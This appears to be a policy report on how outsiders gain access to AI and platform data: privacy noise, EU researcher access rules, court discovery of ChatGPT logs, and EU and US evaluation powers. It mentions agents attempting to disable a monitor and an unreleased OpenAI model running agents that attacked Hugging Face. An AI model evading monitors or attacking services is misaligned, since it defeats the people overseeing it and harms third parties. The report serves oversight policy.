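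When a query counts people, adding or removing one person changes the true answer by at most 1. The system can then satisfy the definition by adding noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε. The probability density of noise of size x is

(ε/2) × e^(−ε|x|)

Shifting this curve by 1 changes its height at any point by a factor of at most e^ε, as the definition requires. With ε = 0.1, the true counts of 212 and 211 might be reported as 205 and 219, and a reviewer could learn almost nothing about the woman in the legal department from the difference.

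| ε | Noise scale | Noise stays within this range 95 percent of the time | Highest certainty an attacker can reach from one answer, starting at 50 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | ±3 | 73.1 percent |
| 0.5 | 2 | ±6 | 62.2 percent |
| 0.1 | 10 | ±30 | 52.5 percent |

An attacker could ask the same question 100 times and average the answers, which would shrink the typical error to a tenth. To prevent this, the system gives each reviewer a privacy budget. The ε values of separate queries add up, so a reviewer with a total budget of 1 can ask only ten questions at ε = 0.1. The two queries in the differencing attack would together use 0.2, which limits the attacker's certainty to 55 percent. *LinkedIn's Audience Engagements API* describes a service that enforces such a budget for marketing statistics.

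Chatbot logs need more noise than this if one user can have many conversations. Suppose the query counts conversations instead of people, and each user can contribute up to 50. Removing one user could then change the answer by 50, so the noise scale has to rise to 50/ε. At ε = 0.1, the answer would often be wrong by several hundred.

### Why noise hides rare failures

Noise that protects one person also hides a single incident. In the earlier example, a developer has 1 million transcripts, 10 of which show an agent trying to disable a monitor. A reviewer asks for the number of attempts, and the system adds Laplace noise that protects each transcript. The reviewer raises an alarm only if the answer exceeds a threshold, set so that a developer with no attempts would trigger a false alarm 5 percent of the time. At ε = 0.1, that threshold is 23.

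| Real attempts | Chance of an alarm at ε = 1 | Chance of an alarm at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 percent | 5 percent |
| 1 | 14 percent | 6 percent |
| 10 | More than 99.9 percent | 14 percent |
| 100 | More than 99.9 percent | More than 99.9 percent |

At the stronger privacy setting, the reviewer would miss the 10 attempts about six times out of seven. But the same noise would hardly affect a study of common failures. If 20,000 of the million transcripts contained toxic answers, an error of 30 would change the count by only 0.15 percent.

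A reviewer looking for rare failures could use more of the privacy budget on one important question, or ask to read the flagged transcripts on site. The reviewer should also ask whose privacy the noise protects. Transcripts of internal tests often contain no user data, and then adding noise to the number of attempts would mainly protect the developer from an unwelcome finding.

### The Christchurch Call pilots

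After the 2019 terrorist attack in Christchurch, New Zealand, more than 120 governments, online services and civil society organizations formed the Christchurch Call to tackle extremist content online. In 2023, its Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes worked with OpenMined to let outside researchers study recommendation algorithms, including those of LinkedIn and the French video site Dailymotion. A technical report followed in 2024. According to OpenMined, Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn, pledged $500,000 to the research.

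At Dailymotion, the researchers asked whether the algorithm gave extra promotion to highly suggestive videos. The company uploaded data that linked each video's title, tags and other details to how strongly the algorithm recommended it. The researchers prepared their code on mock data and submitted it with an explanation. Dailymotion reviewed the proposal and let the code run. The researchers found that the algorithm did not disproportionately promote such videos. Beers and Toner write that the parties avoided an extensive legal review because the researchers never saw the data.

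LinkedIn provided about 70 million rows, according to OpenDP, the project that supplied the differential-privacy software. Each row recorded the top-ranked post in a user's feed during one session. LinkedIn required differential privacy, and its data managers set the privacy budget for each query. The researchers studied how the algorithm distributed job postings across industries. They also found that LinkedIn spread its recommendations more evenly than Dailymotion, where the top 10 percent of videos received 75 percent of recommendations.

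These results show that outsiders can learn something useful from data they can't see, but the findings about safety are modest. LinkedIn's data covered only the post at the top of each feed, so the researchers could not tell what the algorithm placed lower down. Professional posts and videos are also very different, and a few popular videos may attract most of the attention on any video site. None of the questions OpenMined lists concerned extremist content, which was the reason for the Christchurch Call.

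Beers and Toner note that in all of OpenMined's deployments up to then, the data owner could approve or reject every question. Dailymotion's result therefore answers a question the company was willing to allow. Someone judging its algorithm would also want to know which questions, if any, the company had rejected.

### Researcher access under the Digital Services Act

A company can also withdraw voluntary access altogether. Twitter, now X, ended free academic access to its research API in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*).

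Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to give vetted researchers access to non-public data. Their research must address systemic risks in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections, or the measures companies take against those risks.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the procedure. Applicants must prove they belong to a research organization, declare they are independent of relevant commercial interests, disclose their funding and promise to make their results public free of charge. They must also explain why they need each kind of data and how they will keep it secure. The regulator in the country where the platform is established, in most cases Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán, makes the decision.

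If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a "reasoned request", a formal demand for the data. The request sets the start and end dates for access and how the researchers will get the data. They may receive a copy or have to work in a secure processing environment, a system that lets them use the data without taking it away. The operator of that environment must give each researcher an individual login, keep records of access and provide enough computing power for the project. Unlike people using a clean room such as Dailymotion's, the researchers may be able to read individual records.

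The platform can ask the regulator to change the request on two grounds: that it doesn't have the data, or that giving access would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information, including trade secrets. Under the regulation, commercial considerations don't automatically justify refusing access, but they can justify stricter conditions. If the platform disagrees with the regulator's decision, it can ask for mediation at its own expense, but the regulator doesn't have to take part.

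| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Decide on the application | Regulator | 80 working days, with extensions in justified cases |
| Ask for changes | Platform | 15 days |
| Decide on the changes | Regulator | 15 days |
| Ask for mediation | Platform | 5 working days |
| Choose a mediator and begin | Regulator and platform | 20 working days |
| Complete the mediation | Regulator and platform | 40 working days |

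A fully contested request could therefore take nearly eight months even if everyone met the deadlines. A platform can also go to court at any point during the mediation.

Access normally ends on the date in the request, and the platform must tell the regulator within three working days that it has ended. According to Mondaq, a legal news site, access can also be withdrawn at any time if monitoring raises concerns about compliance. Unless the request mentions them, the platform can't add rules on deleting data or using standard analysis tools if these would hinder the research. Researchers approved by a regulator therefore have much firmer terms than METR or Apollo gets from a voluntary agreement.

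### What the applications have produced

Getting that approval has been very difficult. Regulators had received 49 applications by May 19, 2026, after applications opened on October 28, 2025, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most were for data from social media platforms, on subjects such as illegal content, advertising transparency and AI features. No researcher had obtained access by then, a Commission official said in Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026).

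Regulators had still not approved any of the researchers' applications by mid-September. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports this from a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS. Regulators examine the applications closely and send the researchers several rounds of questions. A team comparing several platforms needs a separate application for each.

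One of the first rejections shows how strict the process is. Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi's team applied on opening day for TikTok data about paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They wanted public posts that TikTok's research API did not reliably provide, along with non-public records such as reported content and internal rules for moderators. Two members had taken part in an official pilot of the procedure.

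The Irish regulator rejected the application in February 2026 on five of seven grounds (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026, *If at first you don't succeed*). The team had not adequately proved its status, its independence from commercial interests or its data security, and had not sufficiently justified the data and dates it wanted or explained what it would publish. Some problems were formal. For example, the researchers worked full time at two Dutch universities, but their proof of employment was not in an official language of the Irish regulator.

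Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves. They treated the application like a request for a research grant, when it was a legal procedure whose result someone could challenge in court. They also applied before the regulators had published much of their guidance. They now recommend involving a university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. This is sensible, but it favors large universities, and few researchers have ready access to all those people.

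*Research opportunities and challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act*, which draws on an 18-month pilot, also describes procedural bottlenecks and a severe imbalance between platforms and academics. It recommends simpler procedures and public investment in independent research infrastructure. Simplifying the paperwork would probably help most in the short term, because the applications have stalled with regulators before any platform had to respond.

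Researchers have had more success with public data, which they request directly from the platforms under another part of Article 40. But results vary widely by company. Bruns notes in another post that TikTok approves about three quarters of applications, while X rejects about the same share. The Commission has fined X for failing to comply with the Digital Services Act, in proceedings that partly concerned its duty to share public data.

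The same rules will soon apply to OpenAI. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026, and OpenAI must comply by January 2027, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. Researchers can request data from designated services, including records of content moderation, algorithm changes and pre-release tests of new features. They might therefore be able to study how often ChatGPT gives users false information about an election. Transcripts of unreleased research models, like the one in the Hugging Face attack, would probably fall outside the rules because those models are not part of the designated service.

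### Independence by permission

A reviewer can fully control the conclusions and still depend on the company to learn what questions are possible. Meta's studies of the 2020 US election are an example. The company, then called Facebook, worked with outside academics led by Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker to test how Facebook and Instagram affected voters. In one experiment, some users saw posts in chronological order instead of the algorithm's order for about three months. They spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not measurably change.

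Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the project as its independent rapporteur. In *Science* in 2023, when the first results came out, he judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy but did not think the project was a model for future work with companies. He called the academics' position "independence by permission". Meta's staff handled the raw user data, and the academics relied on them to learn what the project could measure because the staff knew far more about what the company recorded.

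The academics defended their independence by citing rules they had agreed with Meta in advance. They took no payment from the company and registered their analyses before carrying them out. They had the final say over the text of each paper, and Meta could object only on legal or privacy grounds. They needed Meta's cooperation to change what thousands of people saw in their feeds.

Those rules defend well against a company that wants to suppress an unwelcome answer. They do much less about questions the academics never thought to ask because they didn't know the relevant data existed. Clean rooms make this problem worse, because a reviewer who can't browse the records is less likely to find something unexpected.

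The Digital Services Act removes the need for the company's permission, but it only partly helps researchers know what to ask for. Platforms must publish catalogues of their data, but Bruns reports that these are still superficial. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, points out that Article 40 never defines "data", and argues that platforms use this gap to narrow the term to anonymous, aggregated datasets they have defined themselves. Researchers can legally request records missing from a catalogue, but they first have to guess that the records exist and describe them well enough to convince a regulator.

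## Court-ordered inspection: ChatGPT conversations in the New York Times case

Researchers who use the Digital Services Act have to convince a regulator before a platform must give them anything. During the discovery stage of a US lawsuit, each side can demand evidence directly from the other, and a judge can enforce the demand. In the copyright cases against OpenAI in New York, judges have ordered the company to hand over 108 million ChatGPT conversations.

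The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on December 27, 2023, alleging that they had copied millions of its articles. The case is now one of a group of 16 lawsuits by publishers and authors, according to the National Law Review (2026). OpenAI argues that training on articles is fair use, which US copyright law allows without permission.

The publishers wanted training data to show what OpenAI had copied and users' conversations to show how often ChatGPT repeated it. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang handles the disputes over evidence. District Judge Sidney Stein hears objections to her orders, but he can overturn them only if they are clearly wrong or contrary to law.

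### The inspection room

In September 2024, OpenAI told the court that it had no tools for searching its training data efficiently. It offered to let the plaintiffs search the data themselves in a "sandbox", a room in San Francisco with laptops that OpenAI supplied. Under the rules Futurism described, the authors' representatives had to show identification and sign a visitor's log and a non-disclosure agreement. They worked in a secure room on a computer with no internet connection and could not bring in electronic devices. They might be allowed to take notes, but they could not copy any data.

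Restrictions like these usually come from a protective order, in which a judge limits who may see confidential evidence and what they may do with it. The federal court in northern California publishes a model order for trade secret cases. Under it, the side producing a document assigns it to a tier. "Attorneys' eyes only" material goes to the other side's outside lawyers and experts but not to most of its employees. Source code can have a stricter tier, which allows reading on an isolated computer and printing only limited portions. Before showing an expert the most sensitive material, lawyers must name that expert to the other side, which can object. When the case ends, everyone has 60 days to return or destroy what they received.

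The sandbox worked badly. In the July 2026 motion described below, the publishers, who call themselves the News Plaintiffs (2026), counted nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. They said OpenAI refused to install some of their software and shut down searches that were still running. In November 2024, they reported that OpenAI engineers had erased their programs and search results from one machine. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* says instead that the Times had requested a change to the machine, that this change wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive, and that the Times only needed to run its searches again.

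Even by OpenAI's account, reviewers lost work because OpenAI ran the computers. The publishers then spent another three months negotiating searches that OpenAI would run itself.

### Keeping conversations that users had deleted

When ChatGPT users delete conversations, OpenAI normally erases them after about 30 days. The publishers feared that it was erasing evidence. In January 2025, Wang refused to make OpenAI keep everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymize the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI cited users' wishes and privacy laws around the world. On May 13, Wang's *Order* (2025) directed OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even those that users or privacy laws required it to erase.

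Stein upheld the order in June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he did so because it was a "permissible inference" that some people would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. Most people surely delete chats for other reasons, but if even a few do it to hide copying, the remaining chats will understate how often copying happens, and nobody can measure the difference after OpenAI has erased the rest.

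The order exempted business customers on the Enterprise plan, users of the education plan and customers with a zero-retention agreement, according to eWeek. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations* (2025) ended the duty to keep newly deleted conversations on September 26, 2025, after about four and a half months. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already set aside, except for conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep saving conversations from accounts linked to websites the publishers had listed.

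### How many conversations to hand over

ChatGPT's logs contain tens of billions of conversations, and OpenAI has to decompress older ones before their text can be searched. The two sides therefore negotiated over a sample.

| Date | Proposal or order | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Publishers' first proposal | 1.4 billion |
| June 2025 | OpenAI's offer of a sample to search | Up to 20 million |
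| Summer 2025 | Publishers' motion, before they accepted 20 million | 120 million |
| October 2025 | OpenAI's proposal to hand over only relevant chats | Roughly 200 to 1,200 |
| November 2025 | Wang's order | All 20 million |
| March 2026 | Wang's second order | A further 88 million |

The October figure comes from the publishers' estimate that 0.001 to 0.006 percent of conversations might involve their articles. OpenAI wanted to find those conversations with search terms and keep the rest private. In its objection to the November order, OpenAI (2025) argued that the publishers had asked only for chats related to their content. It said people use ChatGPT to write intimate letters, manage their money and ask about their immigration status. It also cited a case in which an appeals court stopped a judge from forcing the disclosure of wiretapped calls without first limiting them to the relevant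 ones.

The publishers replied that negotiating search terms would reveal their lawyers' strategy. Searches also miss relevant material, as the Hugging Face inquiry found when OpenAI selected transcripts by keyword. In a letter to Wang, the News Plaintiffs (2025) called the privacy concern a pretext for withholding evidence.

In her *Order* of November 7, 2025, Wang sided with the publishers. She held that OpenAI had not explained why de-identification and the existing protective order failed to protect its users. She also noted that OpenAI, when arguing about sampling methods, had relied on a music publishers' case in which the judge ordered Anthropic to produce its whole sample of 5 million records. OpenAI answered that Anthropic had offered to produce them, and that the judge had therefore never weighed the privacy of users who objected.

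Stein affirmed Wang's decision on January 5, 2026. He considered users' privacy interest weaker than that of people whose calls were wiretapped, because users voluntarily gave their words to OpenAI. He also found no precedent requiring a court to choose the least burdensome form of discovery. The Data Privacy and Security Insider (2026) explains that even chats unrelated to the publishers could be relevant to OpenAI's fair use defense. If OpenAI argues that copying is rare, for example, its opponents need the full sample to check the rate.

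That is a good reason to give experts the whole sample, but not to let people read all of it. The judges' view of users' privacy is less convincing. A person who tells a chatbot about a divorce has chosen to share it with the company that runs the chatbot, not with that company's opponents in court. Those users had no lawyer in the dispute. OpenAI argued for their privacy, but it also had its own reasons to withhold the logs.

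### Why removing names may not be enough

De-identification removes or masks details that point directly to a person, such as names, email addresses and phone numbers. The remaining details can still identify someone in combination. Suppose a user mentions being a vet in a town of 50,000 and going through a divorce. If, to invent some numbers, one resident in 2,000 is a vet and one vet in 25 is divorcing, the expected number of matches is

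50,000 × 1/2,000 × 1/25 = 1

A neighbor could probably guess who wrote the conversation, and would then learn everything else in it.

In its objection, OpenAI cited the internet company AOL's 2006 release of searches by 650,000 users. AOL had removed the users' names, but two New York Times reporters identified one woman from her searches. AOL had grouped each person's searches under a number, so the reporters could combine clues from many searches. A single chat usually contains fewer clues than months of searches, but a long one about a medical or legal problem may contain more.

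Masking more words reduces this risk but can make the evidence useless. The 20 million conversations OpenAI delivered on December 15, 2025 contained more than 19 billion redactions made by an AI tool, or about 950 per conversation. Wang called the result "unusable" at a hearing a month later. OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions on January 22, a week before the deadline for gathering facts. The publishers complained that even this version hid some of their own names and web domains, which they needed to search for. Adding random noise, as a data clean room does, protects totals but doesn't help someone who has to read the text.

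The protective order reduces the remaining risk by limiting how many people can try to recognize a user and what they can do with what they learn, though it doesn't make users harder to recognize. If an expert recognized a neighbor and told a friend, the judge could punish the expert. OpenAI says it also set up access controls to prevent the Times from copying or printing conversations that aren't directly relevant. These measures work well against gossip or misuse by people who fear a judge, but less well against a hacker who breaks into an expert's computer.

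### Twenty-four copies in 20 million conversations

OpenAI's expert found 24 instances of verbatim copying in the sample, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). OpenAI says the publishers' own experts found similarly tiny rates.

A count of 24 in 20 million is a rate of 1.2 per million. If the sample was random and the instances were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 0.8 to 1.8 per million. A sample of 5 million would probably have contained only about six instances, with an interval of roughly 0.4 to 2.6 per million. The larger sample therefore helped OpenAI too, by making its low estimate more precise. At 1.2 per million, 10 billion conversations would still contain about 12,000 verbatim copies.

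However, the sample was not fully random. The publishers say OpenAI replaced about 10 percent of the conversations they had selected, because it had deleted some and failed to process others. If the missing 2 million had copied articles at ten times the rate of the rest, the original sample would have contained about 46 instances instead of 24, which is still rare. More specifically, the publishers complain that the replacements underrepresented chats in which ChatGPT fetched news from the web. Those chats matter to their claim that ChatGPT replaces visits to their sites.

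The rate may also partly reflect the effect of a filter that OpenAI built to block copied text. The 88 million further conversations date from before the filter was introduced, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). They are probably better evidence of what the models did without the filter, but they contain no chats that used web pages.

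### What a judge can enforce

OpenAI fought the demand for its logs for more than a year and still had to comply. In the voluntary arrangements, a developer could usually refuse a request or leave. OpenAI's embedded assessors, for example, have to take disputes to bodies within OpenAI's organization. Wang, who works for neither side, rejected the redactions within a month of the delivery.

A court can also question people under oath, which makes it harder for a developer to hide that a record exists. In January 2026, OpenAI sent an employee, Vincent Monaco, to testify about its data. In March, Wang found that Monaco had not been properly prepared and that the pattern of objections had "impeded, delayed and frustrated" the questioning, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a site that follows AI copyright cases. Monaco had to testify again in April. Wang's March order also gave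 the publishers the 88 million conversations.

The publishers say his second appearance revealed that OpenAI had misled the court for two years. They allege that OpenAI had already built tools to search for their articles and had de-identified 78 million conversations by June 2023. On July 9, 2026, they asked for sanctions. Under Rule 37 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can bar a party from using evidence, treat disputed facts as proven, or make the party pay the other side's costs. If a party destroyed electronic evidence to keep it from an opponent, the judge can tell the jury to assume the evidence was unfavorable to that party.

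OpenAI denied blocking discovery. In August, it accused the publishers of trying to "rewrite history" and said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars on discovery, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). Wang's criticism of the first testimony is a judicial finding, but the two-year deception is the publishers' allegation. If the allegation is true, it shows a limit of court orders, because a judge who relies on a false account of what a company can search may approve the wrong sample.

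Judges can also discipline the reviewing side. According to OpenAI, the plaintiffs cited a study without disclosing that their lawyers had funded it. OpenAI says the court granted its motion over the study in October 2026, and the plaintiffs withdrew the study.

### Evidence gathered for one claim

Discovery is meant to gather evidence for the lawsuit. The 20 million conversations could also show how often ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice or how it answered people considering suicide, but the publishers' experts have no reason to look into either question because the answers wouldn't help prove copyright infringement. A typical protective order would also bar them from using the records for a separate safety study.

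The public sees much less than the parties do. Monaco's testimony is largely blacked out in public court papers, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The publishers' motion describes a search that compared log samples to investigate the deletions, but the results are hidden. Judges can limit this secrecy. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Can't Shield 'Sensitive' Files From Public Eye in IP Suit* (2025) reports that Wang refused to seal parts of some filings that OpenAI called highly sensitive. But the arguments that may decide the case are still partly secret. When the parties asked Stein in September 2026 to rule without a trial, the public versions of their filings hid traffic figures and revenue comparisons, according to PPC Land.

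The process is also too slow to catch a dangerous model before its release. The publishers asked for conversation logs in May 2024 and received the more readable version 20 months later. They had sought chats from December 2022 to November 2024, so if the final sample covered the same period, even the newest chats were more than a year old when they arrived. By July 2026, the dispute over evidence had involved at least 14 motions, 11 hearings and six settlement conferences. The Times had spent more than $28 million on its lawsuits against AI companies, including a separate one against Perplexity (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). Few safety researchers could afford that, and any who could would still need a legal claim of their own.

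As of November 2, 2026, the parties were still waiting for Stein's ruling (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). The case could go to trial, where more of the evidence might become public, or the parties could settle first. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case brought by book authors. If OpenAI settled, the publishers' experts would normally have to return or destroy the conversations, and most of what they learned from them could stay secret.

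## Legal powers and common standards for access

A court can force a developer to open its records, but only to give someone evidence for their lawsuit. A regulator with its own power of inspection doesn't need a lawsuit. The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission this power over companies that build general-purpose AI models. The United States and the United Kingdom still depend mainly on the companies' consent.

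### What the European Commission can demand

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can ask a developer for documents and other information under Article 91 of the EU AI Act. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power the foundation of enforcement, because the office can't judge whether a company is obeying the law without knowing what its models can do and how it trained them.

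The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the office test a model directly on two grounds. The office can do so if the information it obtained under Article 91 isn't enough to show whether the developer is complying with the Act. It can also test a model to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers from the most capable models, especially after a formal alert from the Commission's panel of independent scientists. The request for access must state its purpose, its deadline and the fines for refusing.

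The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission ask for an API, source code, model weights or the machines that host the model. The Commission can also ask to inspect and change the system's state during a test, and its access can include everything the developer's own employees have. It can set minimum connection speeds, and the developer must not add restrictions that seriously hinder the evaluation. Rules like these would have helped the publishers who complained that their searches in OpenAI's inspection room were repeatedly interrupted.

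The regulation covers access to the model and doesn't mention transcripts of the model's past actions. The Commission could probably obtain those through employee-level access or an Article 91 request. But unlike US bank examiners, it has no power under Article 92 to question staff under oath.

The Commission can also require a developer to switch off logging of the Commission's access, as far as necessary to keep the evaluation confidential. This keeps the test questions from leaking into training and stops the developer from working out what the Commission suspects. The Commission relies on the developer to comply, whereas secure enclaves offer similar protection through hardware.

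Switching off the logs could make it harder to detect a thief using an expert's login. METR took weeks to notice its stolen key in March 2026, even though its systems were recording activity. The Commission could reduce this risk by keeping its own access log that the developer can't read.

### Who carries out an evaluation, and who sees the results

The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work, choosing them through an open call, from a standing list or from its scientific panel. When it judges their independence, it must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources they share with a developer, and their contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object in writing to an expert, but the Commission decides. OpenAI, by contrast, approves each member of Transluce's staff.

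Experts must keep what they learn confidential and maintain adequate security throughout their appointment. The Commission can dismiss an expert who fails to do so or whose independence comes into serious doubt.

Neither Article 92 nor the regulation requires the Commission to publish what an evaluation finds. When the Commission seeks to fine a developer, the regulation allows it to require the developer to justify each claim of confidentiality and briefly describe each passage it has removed. If the developer doesn't, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. The Commission can also disclose a genuine secret if there is an overriding interest in doing so, after giving the developer a chance to object.

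Under the EU's rules, a public authority has the final say over redactions, subject to the courts. In METR's assessment of Anthropic, the company had that power. However, the EU's rules mainly help an accused company see the evidence against it, and they don't guarantee the public a report.

### What the Commission has done so far

The Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2026, and the regulation on evaluations followed on August 10. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings.

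According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. Asked by a journalist about the incidents with OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on September 11 that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

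As of early December, the Commission had not publicly announced an evaluation under Article 92, so outsiders don't know how quickly the Commission could get employee-level access or whether a developer would challenge the demand in court.

Some European politicians want the AI Office to act faster. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) describes criticism in October of the pace of enforcement and the resources for it. Sending formal requests within three weeks was a quick start, but requesting documents is much easier than inspecting a frontier model.

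The Commission has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. An employee who fears losing their job for talking to an embedded assessor can instead use it to report a possible breach of the Act.

### Records that the law doesn't reach

Inspectors can only review records that have been kept. The AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to log events automatically, and their providers must keep the logs for at least six months. But the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 for standalone systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

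The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document how they trained and tested them, but it doesn't similarly require them to keep logs. A developer could delete an internal agent's transcripts before the AI Office had any reason to ask for them. In the New York Times case, a judge stopped similar deletions, but only more than a year into the lawsuit.

The Act may not cover every model either, because it regulates models that companies place on the EU market. Stan reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but a research model that a company does not plan to release could fall outside the rules. This gap could be very important, since OpenAI's unreleased research model ran most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

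### The Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

That chapter commits developers of the most capable models to using qualified independent evaluators as well as their own staff. They promise evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources" (quoted in Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*). Where appropriate, this includes access to a model's internals and to versions without safeguards. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

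A developer can skip the outside evaluation in two main cases. The first is when its model is similar to, or at least as safe as, one already shown to be safe enough. The second is when it searched early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. In the second case, it has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The second exception is realistic, because few organizations can do this work. But a developer could offer unattractive terms and then report that no suitable evaluator had accepted. The code would be stronger if developers had to publish the terms they offered.

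The code also covers research after release. Signatories agree to give suitable outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. They also agree not to train on the evaluators' tests without permission and not to retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. A developer's disclosure policy normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. Transluce has no comparable right to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

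The code uses the word "sufficient", but Hurel and colleagues point out that there is no agreed definition of sufficient access. The time limit also appears to be flexible in practice, since Claude Sonnet 4.5's evaluators were given a week.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the name Trump now uses for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes its four layers of control:

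- Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended.
- An internal team that checks those controls.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the others and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The accord creates no legal duty but leaves room for later laws or regulations. Trump called it "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described it as only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

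In December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. Under the timetable reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), they have until January 31, 2027, to put in place minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls. A company could therefore hire its auditor a month before its standards are in place. The timetable doesn't set a date for finishing the audit.

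The accord also doesn't define who is qualified to audit or what makes an auditor independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One might give a team employee-like access for months, while another might pay a firm to read its policies for a week. Desai's company sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from stricter qualifications, but the accord does leave these standards undefined.

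### Federal testing and state laws

The US government also tests models through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. New agreements in May 2026 covered Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). They give the government access to models before release. They include Microsoft, which did not sign the White House accord and so is not covered by the evaluator pledge.

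CAISI has no general legal power to demand a model, and its priorities depend on the president. Hurel and colleagues note that its mandate shifted in 2025 toward national security, including weaknesses in foreign AI systems. That focus suits tests of hacking or weapons knowledge better than a public check on whether a developer's own monitors work.

Federal policy can change quickly. According to The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026), the May agreements were renegotiated versions of Biden-era arrangements and were announced after the Trump administration had taken a hands-off approach. Later that month, Trump postponed signing an order on AI oversight, but he signed another less than two weeks afterward (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*).

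State laws are more durable but require little outside access. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they use outside evaluators to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, which could be none. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly independent audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

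New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar to SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report a serious safety incident. Neither law requires developers to admit an outside evaluator, but both make it riskier for a company to mislead the public about its safety work, because the state can seek penalties.

Trump has opposed this kind of state regulation. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) says an order he signed in December 2025 was meant to protect AI companies from inconsistent and costly state rules.

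### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute is a government evaluator that works mainly through voluntary agreements. Hurel and colleagues report that it assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. It also took part in the 2024 secure-enclave pilot with Anthropic.

A government institute has advantages over a private evaluator because it doesn't need developers' fees and can draw on secret knowledge about cyberattacks or weapons. But it can't fine a developer for refusing to provide a transcript, as the European Commission can, so it has to preserve good relations with developers, as METR does.

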